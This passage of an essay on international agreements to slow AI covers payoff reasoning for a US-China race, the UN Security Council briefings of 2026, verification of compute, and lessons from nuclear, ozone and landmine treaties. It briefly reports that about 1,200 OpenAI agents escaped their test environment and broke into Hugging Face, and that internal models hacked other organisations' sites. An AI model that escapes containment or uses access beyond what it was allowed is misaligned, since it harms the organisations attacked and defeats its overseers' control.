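With a 2 percent risk, racing is better for each government whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stopped. This is the same prisoners' dilemma as in the ten-country example, so an agreement would need penalties. With a 20 percent risk, racing is still better if the other government races, so neither would stop first. But a government that knows the other has stopped does best to stop too, so the agreement mainly has to assure each government that the other has stopped.

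The dividing line in this example is 10 percent, though the payoffs are invented and a larger prize would move it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, while Trump mocks such warnings. The example helps to explain why the two sides talk past each other. Opponents of a pact expect China to cheat, which makes sense if cheating would benefit it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. That is more plausible if both governments fear the same disaster.

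The dispute continued after an accident in the spring of 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trager treats the attack as a reason for international rules, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned the Security Council against decisions driven by fear. He considers unequal access to powerful AI the biggest risk, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions.

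The UN has set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, much as expert panels do for the ozone treaty. Guterres, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, called the panel an early warning system. It may narrow disagreement, but West Germany's response to acid rain suggests governments will pay more attention to damage at home.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to chips, records and employees could make training as hard to hide as a plane taking off from a busy airport. Dossier objects that AI gives off no gas for a satellite to detect, and that nobody could check companies throughout a country as large and authoritarian as China. Both are partly right. A large data centre is hard to conceal because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity,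 but an outsider cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Verification would therefore need the kind of on-site access that Khrushchev refused. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, expects China to sign an agreement and break it. The fear is reasonable, since the Soviet Union did this with the biological weapons treaty, though that treaty had no inspectors.

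### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

At a summit in New Delhi in February, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI and warned against "centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). China, by contrast, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries in July, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

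On 23 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

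Kratsios replied that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control" and that other countries should make their own laws. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation but also attacked major powers that sought "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). The United States could also veto any Security Council order on AI.

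In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Their economic officials have since discussed financial stability and misuse of AI, according to The Korea Times, which proposes adding loss of control, joint monitoring of incidents and crisis procedures. AI was at the top of the agenda for a meeting that Trump and Xi Jinping planned for September (Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026)). In December Trager still described their cooperation on safety as weak and full of mistrust. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be the easiest thing to add. Like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, it would require almost nothing until something went wrong, and it would not slow either country's work on AI. But an AI company might keep an incident secret, which is harder to do with a nuclear accident because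 neighbouring countries can detect it.

Other governments acted without the two leaders. Finland and Norway led a declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, calling for AI to remain under human direction and for governments to explore whether they need a new institution. The Paris Call for AI Security followed on 9 November, with principles for political leaders and the AI industry to sign.

Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). That condition would penalize staying out, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did.

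Macron was speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council and called for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and shared methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

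Reaching an agreement within a year would be fast but possible. Governments wrote the two nuclear accident conventions in five months and the landmine ban in about fourteen. In both cases, negotiators started with a draft or guidelines and a fairly narrow aim, but Guterres asked for something much broader. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

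### The campaign for an agreement

The campaign began among people who work on AI. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. In the summer of 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the industry of disregarding the danger.

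The closest comparison is with the atomic scientists of late 1945 and 1946, who also knew the technology first-hand, warned about a danger that outsiders barely understood and quickly won a hearing in Washington. They had no allies in Moscow who could press Stalin, and Dossier argues that alarm about AI is much less common in China than in the United States. The difference between the rival countries is smaller than in 1946, because prominent Chinese researchers signed the 2023 statement. The atomic scientists did, however, persuade their government to propose international control, which today's campaigners have not come close to doing.

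Campaigners against CFCs in 1974 also began with a prediction of harm that nobody had yet observed. But shoppers could switch to deodorants without CFCs, and campaigners could soon sue the government under American law. Users would find it harder to boycott AI products, and a boycott might not stop a company with patient investors from training its next model.

The companies' position also partly resembles DuPont's in the ozone case. DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs when it expected American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible". But the Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused training after their internal models hacked other organisations' sites, then largely resumed it once they had strengthened their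 safeguards. Each can say that it would slow down if the others did. The Trump administration isn't threatening the kind of national rules that moved DuPont, so neither company needs a treaty to avoid something worse.

At a G7 meeting in mid-2026, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the offer but add other participants and a means of enforcement. In the 1970s, oil companies likewise offered their own methods for keeping oil out of the sea. Governments got them to accept binding equipment rules partly because the United States was threatening to impose stricter ones.

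AI campaigners also disagree about what to ask for. Miotti argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligence should be prohibited because no known method would let people control it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The company employees asked for tools to slow development, and others want tests or standards. The landmine campaign had one demand that a reporter could repeat in a sentence, while the small arms campaign had many and achieved less. A ban on superintelligence is simple enough to be a slogan, but governments would have to define something that does not yet exist, whereas landmine campaigners could show officials a mine and introduce them to victims.

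Like the landmine campaign, the AI campaign has the sympathy of some middle-sized governments, and more than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, admit only AI products that pass agreed safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They hope to have a common programme ready for a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Restricting market access would put pressure on American and Chinese companies even if neither government signed, which the landmine treaty could not do. But if the companies refused the tests, these countries might have to go without the most capable models, and their own businesses would probably be the first to object.
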